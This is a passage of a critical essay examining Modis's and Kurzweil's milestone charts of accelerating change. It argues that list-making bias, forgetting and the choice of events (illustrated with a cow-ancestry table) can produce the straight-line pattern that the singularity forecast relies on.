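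To find it, he divided the past into buckets of time and counted the events in each. He made the buckets wider the further back they went. Equal widths would not have worked, because century-long buckets would have numbered about 155 million, nearly all empty, and the latest million-year bucket would have held everything from cave art to the Internet. He chose the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of events, and the peak of each cluster gave him the date of a canonical milestone. There were 28, starting with the Big Bang and ending with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he placed five years before 2000.

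A canonical date is therefore an average for several events and can differ from the date of the event the milestone is named after. The "Cambrian explosion" cluster also includes the first trees, insects and reptiles. Its date is 430 million years ago, although the lists that name the Cambrian explosion date the explosion itself to 500 to 550 million years ago. The date for the cluster that includes the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is about ten million years too recent.

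The method also helps produce the pattern it is meant to reveal. Suppose events had happened at a steady rate, and someone sorted them into buckets that were each twice as wide as the next more recent one. Taking one date from each bucket would still give a list of milestones that crowded toward the present. The buckets can't explain all the crowding in Modis's data, however. About thirty of the events he collected fall within the last 10,000 years. If his events were spread evenly over 15 billion years, almost certainly none would fall in that period. The lists themselves crowd toward the present, but the buckets make the crowding look more regular.

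### Measuring change by the wait that follows

Modis also wanted to know how much change each milestone had introduced, for example whether the Cambrian explosion mattered more than speech. Nobody has a unit that covers both. He started from "punctuated equilibrium", the theory of the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould that evolution alternates between long periods of little change and short bursts of rapid change. Modis reasoned that a milestone is more important if it changes more, and also if the world then stays as it is for longer. He wrote this as a formula:

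Importance = change introduced × time to the next milestone

His next step was to assume that all the milestones are equally important. If *I* is their shared importance, the change introduced by milestone *i* is

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where ΔTᵢ is the gap between that milestone and the next. Halving the gap doubles the change. In the 2002 paper ΔC stands for added complexity, while Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes it more loosely as change.

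In the canonical list, 1.9 billion years separate the origin of life from the first eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus), and 316 years separate the printing press from the steam engine. By the formula, the printing press and the other events in its cluster introduced about six million times as much change as the origin of life. The assumption of equal importance lets Modis calculate the change from dates alone.

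The assumption also allowed Modis to combine the lists. An author who names forty events in a period must be including less important ones than an author who names ten, so Modis scaled the lists so that each gave the same total change over the same period.

But "change" in this sense is only the reciprocal of the gap between milestones, so a graph of rising change contains no information beyond a graph of shrinking gaps. If some milestones are more important than others, comparisons of the change they introduced are wrong by the same factor. Someone who thought the origin of life a million times more important than the printing press would find that the press introduced only six times as much change, rather than six million.

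The formula also makes the change attributed to a milestone depend on how soon the next one came. The cluster containing DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy came 45 years before the Internet. If the Internet had come 90 years after that cluster, the formula would assign the cluster half as much change, although its discoveries would have been the same.

Modis uses Pareto's rule to defend treating the milestones as equally important. In this case, the rule means that the top 20 percent of milestones account for 80 percent of all complexity. He argues that if he keeps only the most important ones, they must be of comparable importance. But Pareto's rule suggests the opposite, because it describes very unequal quantities, such as wealth, and the inequality usually continues at the top. Some billionaires, for example, have a hundred times as much money as others.

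Modis (2026) still uses the formula, applying it in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* to 14 milestones from the control of fire to artificial intelligence. He calls treating the milestones as equally important a simplification, but defends it because each was important enough to reshape later human development. Milestones could all meet that standard and still differ greatly in importance.

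The longest gap in the canonical list is over a hundred million times the shortest, so the trend would still appear even if the milestones varied randomly in importance by a factor of a hundred. But the results would be misleading if importance fell steadily toward the present, which could happen if people included recent events too readily.

### Kurzweil's four charts

Kurzweil plotted the gaps between events directly, without using Modis's formula. Three of the charts are log-log plots. Their horizontal axis shows the age of each event, with the oldest on the left, and their vertical axis shows the time to the next event. The other chart has a linear time axis.

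Each point therefore combines an event's age with the time until the next event. In the canonical list, the wheel and writing date from 4,907 years ago, and the next milestone, Greek democracy, came 2,470 years later. Their point is therefore just under 5,000 years along the bottom axis and about 2,500 years up. The height shows only how long it was until something else on the list happened, not how long people took to invent the wheel or how quickly they adopted it.

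In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's charts show the time to the next event on the vertical axis, which he calls the "paradigm-shift time". Elsewhere in the book, his evidence for the paradigm-shift rate is a different quantity, how quickly people adopted inventions such as the telephone. The historian Andrey Korotayev, who reanalysed the data in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), thinks that plotting the time to the next event made the charts harder for Kurzweil to interpret.

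Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots his own list of events, with 22 labelled points from the origin of life to the personal computer. The World Wide Web has no point of its own because it only marks the end of the wait after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down from left to right. Kurzweil's source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, show that he took care over the dates. They cite research on carbon in ancient rocks from Greenland, an early reptile-like skeleton from Scotland and a Stone Age hut in Israel, as well as the Computer History Museum's timeline. The notes support the dates but not the choice of these 22 events.

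Another chart plots the same list with a linear time axis, so only the vertical axis is logarithmic and most of the points crowd against the right-hand edge. Kurzweil says this version shows the acceleration "more dramatically" but hides the details. Exponentially shrinking gaps would form a straight line on this chart, but the points descend gradually across most of it and then plunge at the end.

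To show that the pattern did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil plotted Modis's thirteen lists and two more on a log-log chart. One was a list of 13 "critical transitions" by Richard Coren, which a reviewer had brought to Modis's attention. The other, labeled "Modis 2003" on the chart, was the canonical list, so it was largely an average of lists already plotted.

The points form a thick band instead of a line. Kurzweil attributes this to "noisiness", because authors date the same event differently and choose events by different criteria. A logarithmic axis makes disagreements about dates look small. The latest and earliest dates for the control of fire differ by more than a million years, but the gap between them on the chart is only three-quarters of the distance between one power of ten and the next.

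Differences in which events the lists include can move a point further. The museum's list places the first vertebrates 70 million years after the Cambrian explosion. On a list from Jean Heidmann's book *Cosmic Odyssey*, the next event after the Cambrian explosion is the appearance of the human relative *Australopithecus*, 496.5 million years later. The Cambrian explosion is therefore seven times higher on the scale for Heidmann than for the museum, mainly because Heidmann left out everything in between. Modis had scaled the lists to allow for differences like this, but Kurzweil plotted the gaps without scaling them.

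Some points also reflect the format of the list they came from. In Sagan's calendar, one day stands for about 41 million years and one second for about 475 years. He described much of the history of animals day by day and most of recorded history second by second, so his points form two nearly level rows, one at about 40 million years and the other at about 500 years. Modis had noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling in the units of the calendar instead of following the spacing of the events. Two other lists end with the present day, which is counted as an event in Kurzweil's data. In one of them, the gap of 100,000 years after the appearance of modern humans is just the time from then until now.

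**The canonical milestones.** The last chart uses Modis's 28 clusters, which give 27 gaps, and the thick band becomes a fairly neat line again. Kurzweil says that clustering essentially removes the noise. It does reduce the effect of disagreements about dates, but averaging can't correct a preference most of the authors share. Some of the neatness also comes from how Modis chose his clusters.

### Gaps of about half the age

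The line is straight because the gap after each milestone is roughly the same fraction of the milestone's age. The dates in this table come from Modis:

| Milestone | Next milestone | Age (years before 2000) | Age of next | Gap | Gap ÷ age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | First eukaryotes | 4.0 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 0.48 |
| Cambrian explosion | First mammals | 430 million | 210 million | 220 million | 0.51 |
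| First stone tools | *Homo sapiens* | 2.2 million | 555,000 | 1.6 million | 0.75 |
| Wheel and writing | Greek democracy | 4,907 | 2,437 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| Printing press | Steam engine | 539 | 223 | 316 | 0.59 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | Internet | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 |

The ages in the table fall by a factor of 80 million from top to bottom, but the ratio never doubles. It averages 0.53 over all 27 gaps, and all but two of the ratios lie between 0.35 and 0.69. The exceptions are the gaps after the first stone tools and after the cluster that includes DNA.

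If every gap were exactly half the age, the points would form a straight line, but the real points scatter around that line. Their positions depend on the date Modis counts back from, because both the line and the ratios use ages. Whether such a line is evidence of acceleration became one of the main disputes about the charts.

### What Kurzweil concludes from the charts

Kurzweil says the charts show "continual acceleration", with biological evolution leading into human technology without a break. He also says the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", because the combined lists show the same trend.

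Using fifteen lists does meet the charge that Kurzweil chose his events to suit his theory, because Boyer, Sagan and the museum's staff had no interest in predicting a Singularity in 2045. But the other compilers, like Kurzweil, were modern humans writing for modern readers, so the lists don't rule out a bias they all shared.

He then adds that order and complexity are the quantities growing exponentially in the charts, but the charts' axes show only time. To infer greater complexity from shorter gaps between milestones, he needs something like Modis's formula and the assumption that milestones are equally important, neither of which he discusses there. Even with the formula, complexity would not grow exponentially in time. Modis had plotted change against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 28, because the recent milestones were too crowded on a time axis for him to fit a curve. On his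 graph, change grows by a roughly constant factor from each milestone to the next, however many years separate them.

Kurzweil also appeals to common sense, writing that little happened in a million years a billion years ago, whereas a quarter of a million years ago events as important as the appearance of our species took only a hundred thousand years. His recent example is the World Wide Web, which a quarter of the population in advanced countries adopted within a decade. That decade is again the time an invention took to spread, not the time between great events.

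### Where the date 2045 comes from

The horizontal axis of the "Countdown to Singularity" charts counts down to the present, although the title suggests 2045. In September 2005 a blogger at the Washington Monthly looked at one of the charts and wondered why the Singularity wasn't "right on our doorstep" instead of 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that "it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot" and that a valid projection needs an ordinary time axis, so by his own account his log-log charts can't give a date for the Singularity.

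The milestone charts are in the book's first chapter, but Kurzweil sets the date in the third, in "Setting a Date for the Singularity," among sections on the physical limits of computers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). It finds that the date is based largely on projected improvements in hardware, together with a guess about how much computing it would take to disrupt human society.

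Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it will add 10²⁶ calculations per second each year. Ten billion human brains would have about the same capacity if each performed 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which is close to his estimate. He dates the Singularity later, to 2045, because machines would only have matched humanity in the early 2030s. By 2045, he expects one year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

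A billionfold increase from equality takes about thirty doublings. If spending stayed the same, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months to fit them into the thirteen years or so before 2045. The steepening curve Kurzweil had fitted to 49 machines reaches the required level in about 2049. If the doubling time instead stayed at one year from the early 2030s, that level would not be reached until the early 2060s.

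The threshold of a billion is a judgement about when human life would be transformed, not a measurement. Lowering it to a million would make the date about seven years earlier on the fitted curve. Adding or removing milestones from the charts would not change the date.

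## Whether the straight line shows acceleration, 2005 to 2012

In September 2005 Kevin Drum, the Washington Monthly blogger who had asked why the Singularity wasn't already imminent, called the chart "Countdown to Singularity" a cheat. He already agreed with Kurzweil that machines would become truly intelligent, but he objected that the chart's points stop about thirty years before the present. Drum extended the line to August 2005 and found that great inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

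This follows from the shape of the line. Each gap is roughly half the age of the event before it, so an event from thirty years ago should be followed by another after about fifteen years, one from last month after about two weeks, and one from this morning within hours. Drum read his figure off a scanned page, but a more exact one would have been no more believable.

Kurzweil objected by email to extending the plot, partly because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He said the plot shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He is right about the future, but Drum had extended the line over past years, from about 1975 to 2005. If the line described how often great inventions arrive, it should have held for those years too. The World Wide Web was about fifteen years old in 2005, so events of the same rank should have followed around 1998 and 2001, with several more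 before Drum wrote. Kurzweil's list has none of these, perhaps because people had not yet recognised them, but in that case the chart depends on how long recognition takes as well as on what happened.

### Benjamin Franklin's chart

Kevin Kelly took the argument further in a 2006 essay on The Technium. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument works for any date.) Kelly thought people would have reached the same conclusion when the first cities appeared or when radio was invented.

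This can be checked with Modis's milestones. The table shows each gap divided by the age of the milestone, as someone would have calculated it in the years 1000, 1800 and 2000. A dash means the next milestone had not yet happened.

| Milestone | Gap to the next (years) | Ratio in 1000 | Ratio in 1800 | Ratio in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cities | 6,093 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Wheel and writing | 2,470 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
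| Greek democracy | 997 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | – | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Printing press | 316 | – | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Steam engine | 123 | – | – | 0.55 |

In every column, the highest ratio is at most about twice the lowest, a difference that is hard to see on an axis covering ten powers of ten. Kelly was therefore right. Someone with these milestones would have found much the same line in 1800, or even in 1000, and it would have pointed to their own time.

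Kelly went too far when he concluded that the singularity "will always be 'near'". He took the straight line for exponential growth, which has no special date. A straight line on this kind of chart indicates hyperbolic growth, which does have one, but the date can't be read from the chart. The invention of writing is almost equally far from 1800, 2000 and 2045, so the older milestones fit all three dates. Kelly's example shows that the chart would look the same whether or not a singularity was near.

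Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that the graphs show only past acceleration. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the Singularity is not a single moment, but argued that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a certain level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and the consequences were enormous.

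This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that no point on an exponential curve can be special. A point can be special because of what the quantity does in the world, just as the last doubling of the lily pads kills the fish. But the milestone charts have only years on their axes, so they don't show when technology will reach a transforming level. Kurzweil recommended extending a different chart, which has an ordinary time axis and plots how quickly people adopted new inventions. That chart covers only a handful of inventions, and his ten-year doubling time came from the last two of them.

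In 2026, a reader of Kelly's newsletter argued that society might suddenly reorganise itself even though the underlying growth was smooth. Kelly agreed that such a transition could come "any day now" and admitted that he had confused it with an explosion of intelligence.

### Why the points fall on a line

Suppose that every gap is the same share, *a*, of the age of the event before it. An event of age *t* is followed after *at* years, so the next event has age

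t − at = (1 − a)t

and the one after that has age (1 − a)²t. Each age is the previous one multiplied by the same factor. On a logarithmic axis equal multiplications are equal distances, so the events are evenly spaced in logarithmic time.

A blog post called *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) imagines someone who wants a timeline to cover both all of history and recent events. An obvious solution is a ruler with evenly spaced marks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. If the list-maker spreads events evenly along this ruler, the gaps between them are automatically proportional to their age, and the points form Kurzweil's line. The post reports that a straight line accounts for 70 percent of the variation in Modis's gaps. This is weaker support than it seems, because the post used linear axes, on which a few of the oldest milestones dominate the fit.

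A better check uses only three facts about Modis's list: it has 28 milestones, the oldest is 15.5 billion years old, and the most recent is 5 years old. If they were evenly spaced in logarithmic time, each gap would be about 55 percent of the older milestone's age. The actual average is 53 percent. With twice as many evenly spaced gaps over the same span, each would be about 33 percent. The height of the line therefore depends on how many milestones the compiler keeps, so it can't measure how fast the world was changing.

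The chart also restricts where points can go, because the gap between one past event and the next cannot be longer than the first event's age. Every point must fall on or below the diagonal where gap and age are equal, so if both axes cover the same range, half the plot is empty whatever happened in history. Any gap longer than a tenth of the age falls within one power of ten below the diagonal, which is a narrow strip on a chart that covers ten powers of ten.

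Points could fall far below the strip if a list included many ancient events close together. One event every 100 million years for the past four billion, for example, would produce a level row of points. But a list with steady spacing can hardly include both the origin of life and recent technology. Kurzweil's last gap, between the personal computer and the Web, is fourteen years, and keeping that spacing back to the origin of life would have required nearly 300 million entries. Anyone who covers such a span in a few dozen events has to leave out far more of the distant past than of the recent past.

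The line is also inconsistent with Kurzweil's claim that the paradigm-shift rate doubles about every ten years. The rate of events is one divided by the gap, or 1/(at), so it doubles whenever the time left before the present halves. It doubles between 2,000 and 1,000 years ago and again between 200 and 100 years ago, but it takes exactly ten years to double only once, between 20 and 10 years ago. Kurzweil allows that the doubling time used to be longer, but on the chart it keeps shrinking toward zero as the present approaches, so the chart doesn't support a ten-year doubling time for the present either. This growth is hyperbolic, and later authors fitted hyperbolas to such lists and calculated dates from them.

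### A chronicler who forgets

*A Cute Gimmick*, an April 2006 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, accepts that technology changes faster now than it did thousands of years ago, but doubts that the chart is evidence of anything deeper. It offers an imagined 1906 version of the chart, in which the printing press is 450 years old, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. Each gap between inventions is 30 to 60 percent of the older one's age, much like the gaps in Modis's list. The post jokes that people looking at this chart should have expected to transcend biology around 1945.

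Its explanation is that people know and care more about recent events. Someone in the Stone Age probably also felt that a lot had happened lately, but we have forgotten most of it. The post adds that Kurzweil's own chart combines the telephone, electricity and radio into one event, although each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer.

Forgetting could produce the entire line even if notable events happened at a steady rate of one a year. If a chronicler can't record them all and keeps an event of age *t* with probability 1.44/*t*, the expected number of kept events with ages between *t* and 2*t* is 1.44 × ln 2, which is 1 for any *t*. (The constant is 1/ln 2, chosen to give whole numbers.)

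| Years ago | Events that happened | Average chance of keeping each | Events kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

The chronicler's list has one event for each doubling of age, so the events are evenly spaced in logarithmic time and form the same straight line as Kurzweil's when plotted his way. Events on the list seem to come a thousand times as often around ten years ago as around ten thousand years ago, although the real rate never changed. A chronicler following the same rule in the year 1000 would have produced a line pointing to the year 1000.

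Chance would decide which events survived, so their spacing would be somewhat irregular. About six points in seven would lie within a factor of ten below the diagonal, forming a thick band like the one Kurzweil got from his fifteen lists. Modis's canonical milestones are more regular, with all but two of their 27 ratios between 0.35 and 0.69. Under random forgetting, only about a third would fall in that range. His clustering probably explains the difference.

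### Doubts from two people who had found the pattern

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), found a similar pattern and then questioned it. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of eighty years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date. The bow and arrow came at 256, agriculture at 128, writing at 64 and Greek democracy at 32. Each distance is half the one before, down to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime. If the halving continued, history would "converge" around 2040.

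Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10 percent, but some of his entries cover too long a period for that margin. The entry at eight lifetimes ago, or about 1400, includes both the Mongol Empire, which peaked in the late 13th century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. Both are more than a hundred years from 1400, while 10 percent of eight lifetimes is 64 years. Entries this broad make it easy to find something important near every mark.

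He also warns readers to be sceptical. He was born in 1963, would like to see the convergence and might not live long past 2040, so he may have noticed the patterns that suited his wishes and ignored others. He thinks the lists Kurzweil used may have a similar bias, because modern people compiled them all.

Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who dates Western printing to around 1444, the European rediscovery of America to 48 years later, and the Reformation to 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 96 years, and history converges in 1540. Other events that seemed important in 1525 could have strengthened the pattern, though we have since forgotten most of them.

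Schmidhuber suggests that individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length as they go further back. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would get about as much memory as the period between four and eight. This would explain why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near.

Modis had a similar thought in 2012. Most of his chapter treats the acceleration as real and argues that it will slow down, but in a closing "afterthought" he plays devil's advocate and asks whether the crowding of milestones is "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or even the internet was.

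Modis writes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern in his milestones, in which case the pattern has nothing to do with 2045 or any other year. This is a significant concession from the person who collected the data, but neither he nor Schmidhuber tested the idea.

### Telling acceleration from forgetting

The number of events on a list from any period reflects how many happened multiplied by the chance that the compiler kept each one. The straight line could therefore come from a steady rate of events with memory fading as 1/*t*, from real hyperbolic acceleration with perfect memory, or from a mixture of the two. If the chance of keeping an event is inversely proportional to the square root of its age, the list's rate rises 10,000-fold between a million years ago and a hundred years ago, while the real rate rises only 100-fold. More lists of the same kind can't separate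 these cases, because their compilers all look back from the same point in time.

Pollmann (1998), in *On forgetting the historical past*, provided some direct evidence about how attention fades by counting how often newspapers mentioned particular calendar years. One year's issues of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* contained more than 73,000 references to years between 1200 and 1993. In each of three newspapers examined back to 1200, the number of mentions was roughly proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the distance from the present. Of eleven types of curve, this one fitted best and accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in ten-year averages. Pollmann and Baayen (2001), in *Computing historical consciousness*, extended the counts to ten collections of text in six languages.

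Experts seem to behave the same way. Pollmann's *The process of cognitive distance* compared the periods covered in a bibliography of historical research with the years mentioned in general English texts. Between 1450 and 1990, the interest of historians and non-historians declined along similar curves. Using specialists' lists, as Modis mostly did, may therefore not remove the bias.

The newspaper counts follow the 1/*t* curve that the chronicler needs, but they could look the same if history really had accelerated hyperbolically, because recent years would then contain more events worth mentioning. In Pollmann's figures, mentions of future years, from 1996 to 2030, also declined roughly as 1/*t*. Nothing had happened in those years yet, so distance from the present seems to matter apart from the number of events.

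Tracking mentions of a single year is a cleaner test, because the number of things that happened in that year stays fixed. The Long Now Foundation describes such a count from Google Books. Mentions of "1951" rose sharply that year, stayed high for three years and fell by half over the next fifteen. Mentions of more recent years peak higher and fade faster. The decline for 1951 was slower than the chronicler's rule predicts, since under that rule mentions would have dropped to a sixth between the third year and the eighteenth. If milestones fade at this slower rate, forgetting explains part of the line, and some of the acceleration could be real.

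Neither count directly measures how likely someone is to call an event a turning point. Lists from earlier centuries would be better evidence. If forgetting causes the crowding, events on a list from 1700 should cluster near 1700 as strongly as events on modern lists cluster near the present, and the older list should include events from shortly before 1700 that modern lists omit. If the acceleration is real and compilers remember well, the older list should show slower change around 1700 than modern lists show near the present. No one in this dispute collected such lists. Schmidhuber's historian is imaginary, and a blogger made up the 1906 chart in 2006.

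In the early 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams thought history was speeding up. His *A Law of Acceleration* compared history to a system of bodies disturbed by a new mass, which accelerates until it reaches a new equilibrium. The forgetting explanation predicts that every generation will have this impression. But Adams lived through rapid industrialisation, so his impression might also have been correct.

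Some quantities don't depend on fame, and world population is one. Modis puts it at about 150 million at the time of Christ, 700 million in the middle of the 17th century and 1.2 billion in 1850. For the 20th century, Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, gives a rise from 1.6 billion to 6 billion. The doubling times follow from these figures:

| Period | Population at start and end | Average doubling time |
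|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1650 | 150 million to 700 million | about 740 years |
| 1650 to 1850 | 700 million to 1.2 billion | about 260 years |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1.2 billion to 1.6 billion | about 120 years |
| 1900 to 2000 | 1.6 billion to 6 billion | about 52 years |

Forgetting can't explain this, even allowing for large errors in the early estimates. Something important about human life accelerated over two thousand years, so the rate of events probably wasn't constant in this period. But population growth later slowed. Modis fits an S-curve to the years since 1900 and finds that population had clearly fallen below an exponential path by the 1980s.

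Population growth might also explain some of the crowding of inventions. The blogger who described the Special Present fallacy had earlier suggested a rate of two breakthroughs per century for every billion people. At that rate, there would be one about every 330 years at the time of Christ and one every eight years in 2000. The acceleration would then be real, but it would come from having more inventors, with no need for each invention to speed up the next. Kurzweil could reply that technology made the larger population possible. Schmidhuber attributes the 20th century's population growth mainly to the Haber-Bosch process for making artificial fertiliser.

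These population figures cover only two thousand of the four billion years since life began. The evidence for the biological part of the charts is partly lost, because erosion and heat destroy old rocks and the fossils in them. To test for acceleration there, researchers would need to count something by a fixed rule and correct for the lost evidence. Kurzweil's charts do neither, so they cannot show whether evolution was speeding up during most of the history they cover.

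## Who chose the events: Modis and Myers, 2006 to 2009

Kurzweil responds to the suspicion that he picked convenient events by saying that the acceleration also appears when he combines fifteen lists, most of them by other people. How much this proves depends on how many of the lists are independent, and on whether their compilers were describing the whole history of life or only the part that led to humans.

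### The fifteen lists

In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked Modis and four other members of its editorial board to review *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis's review, *The Singularity Myth* (2006), was hostile, and he admitted in it that he got fed up and stopped reading at around page 150. But the milestone charts are in the first chapter, and he knew the lists better than anyone because he had collected them. He claimed that all the data for that chapter's graphs came from him. This is true of the chart of fifteen lists, but Kurzweil chose the events for the two "Countdown to Singularity" charts himself.

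Modis wrote that he had tried to find independent lists and "did not succeed very well". Only Sagan's list covered everything from the Big Bang to the 20th century and gave dates. Boyer's list was also complete but had no dates, so Modis supplied them. Modis made another list from his own guesses, and he said that the other twelve lists had heavily biased both of these lists. One list came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on a web page that had since disappeared.

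Modis accused Kurzweil of boasting about fifteen independent sources. Kurzweil's own phrase is "fifteen different lists", but his argument depends on the lists being independent. The fifteenth, the canonical milestones, is an average of thirteen of the others, so it can't be used to confirm them.

Modis's counts of the lists vary. In 2006 he described fourteen lists, twelve of them independent. In 2012 he called the data "thirteen independent timelines", then wrote on the next page that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. Twelve fits his explanation best, since it leaves out Boyer's list, his own list and the average.

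Even twelve is probably too many. One list comes from a 1991 symposium at UCLA on the history of life, and another from a chapter by the anthropologist Phillip Tobias in its proceedings. One entry, "Formation of the oldest rocks known on Earth", was probably copied, since it appears word for word in both the symposium list and Sagan's, in the same place between the origin of life and the oldest fossils.

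Modis added dates to Boyer's list. It now puts the first humans 2.6 million years ago and the widespread use of stone tools 1.7 million years ago, as Sagan's list does, so Modis presumably took these dates from Sagan. Kurzweil's chart therefore includes the same 900,000-year gap twice, as if two people had arrived at it separately.

The lists give Kurzweil the least support in the period that matters most to him. His chart has only seven points for events less than 500 years old. Six come from Modis's own list and the canonical milestones, and the seventh comes from Boyer's list, with a date from Modis. Modis says in his 2002 paper that each cluster from the last hundred years contains only one entry, so the canonical dates for those years aren't averages. For the industrial and computer ages, the apparent agreement among fifteen lists mostly reflects Modis's own work.

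More lists cover the earlier periods, but some show no acceleration on their own. The palaeoanthropologist Donald Johanson and his co-author Blake Edgar supplied a list of 14 human relatives and ancestors, from *Ardipithecus* 4.4 million years ago to *Homo sapiens*. The first six gaps average about 333,000 years and the last six about 367,000. On the symposium list, the last six gaps are all about 100 million years.

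When Kurzweil plots these two lists together, they form two rows at very different heights. Much of the drop between them, which looks like acceleration, comes from the change of subject. Someone summarising all animal life in a few entries has to skip tens of millions of years at a time, while an expert on human fossils separates species that appeared 100,000 years apart. Modis acknowledged this problem in 2006, writing that specialists' lists had given the milestones uneven weights.

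### Cows on the countdown chart

The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events in *Singularly Silly Singularity*, a 2009 post on his blog Pharyngula. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), a blog post that sides with Myers, quotes his main example. Myers pointed out that biologists can divide the ancestry of cows into groups much like those Kurzweil uses for humans, so cows kept pace with primates for the first few billion years of the chart. He asked whether cows had been on course to the Singularity and whether they still were.

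Eight of the 22 points on Kurzweil's chart mark the appearance of a group of animals on the way to modern humans: reptiles, mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. From mammals onward, each group is part of the one before it, so it can't be older. Every living species has a series like this, because biologists classify all species into nested groups.

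After *Homo sapiens sapiens*, the chart switches to art, farming and inventions. It combines some events and separates others without any stated rule. "Art, early cities" is one point, although Modis's list puts rock art nearly 25,000 years before the first cities. Cells with nuclei and multicellular organisms also share a point, although they are more than a billion years apart on his list. But the computer and the personal computer have separate points.

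These choices can change the shape of the line. In 2006 the Technology Liberation Front complained that the telephone, electricity and radio appear as a single event. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. Counting back from 2005, the telephone was 129 years old, and the six-year wait for the power station was about 5 percent of that age. On Kurzweil's line, the wait is roughly half the age, so a separate point for the telephone would sit at about a tenth of the expected height.

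### The cow's family tree

One way to explore Myers's question is to draw the same kind of chart for the domestic cow. Cows and humans shared the same ancestors until about 90 million years ago, so everything on Kurzweil's chart from the origin of life to the first mammals applies to both. The table lists events in the cow's lineage after that split. Its dates are round figures, and published estimates for several of them differ by a quarter or more.

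| Event in the cow's ancestry | Years ago | Wait until the next | Wait ÷ age | Wait ÷ age on a shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split from the line leading to primates | 90 million | 12 million | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Split from horses and carnivores | 78 million | 13 million | 0.17 | left out |
| Split from camels | 65 million | 8 million | 0.12 | left out |
| Split from whales and hippos | 57 million | 12 million | 0.21 | left out |
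| Split from chevrotains, small hornless ruminants | 45 million | 20 million | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Split from deer and giraffes | 25 million | 7 million | 0.28 | left out |
| Split from sheep, goats and most antelopes | 18 million | 8 million | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Split from buffalo | 10 million | 5 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Split from yaks and bison | 5 million | 3 million | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle | 2 million | 1.7 million | 0.85 | 0.85 |
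| Split between zebu and other cattle | 300,000 | 290,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Domestication | 10,500 | – | – | – |

On the shorter list, every wait is between 44 and 97 percent of the event's age. On a log-log plot these points would lie close to a straight line, much like the human ones. Richard Coren's list, one of Kurzweil's fifteen, follows human ancestry from the first apes through the family Hominidae and the genus *Homo* to modern humans. Its ratios for those steps run from 0.72 to 0.86, so without labels a reader would have trouble telling which series was the human one.

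In the full list, the first four waits average about 11 million years and the next four average 10 million, so there is hardly any acceleration between 90 million and 5 million years ago. Leaving out four branchings makes the pace appear to accelerate over the same period. The shorter list is not obviously a cheat, since it keeps the splits at which the ruminants, the cattle family and the cattle genus begin to diversify, and Kurzweil's chart also uses the standard ranks of classification. But a compiler who wanted either result could get it by choosing branchings on honest grounds.

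Both lists speed up in the last five million years. Biologists distinguish more finely among close relatives, so they name splits between types of cattle that they would ignore in a group that died out long ago. Extinction also hides old splits, because a split appears in the table only if both sides have descendants today (the aurochs and domestication entries are not splits), and an old side branch has had much longer to die out than a recent one. Even if species had always split and disappeared at constant rates, the surviving splits would crowd toward the present, an effect biologists call the pull of the present.

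The cow test shows that a line like the one on Kurzweil's chart can appear in the ancestry of an animal that never developed technology, so the line through the mammals is not evidence that technology was approaching. The test doesn't prove that mammal evolution kept a steady pace.

### How Kurzweil could reply

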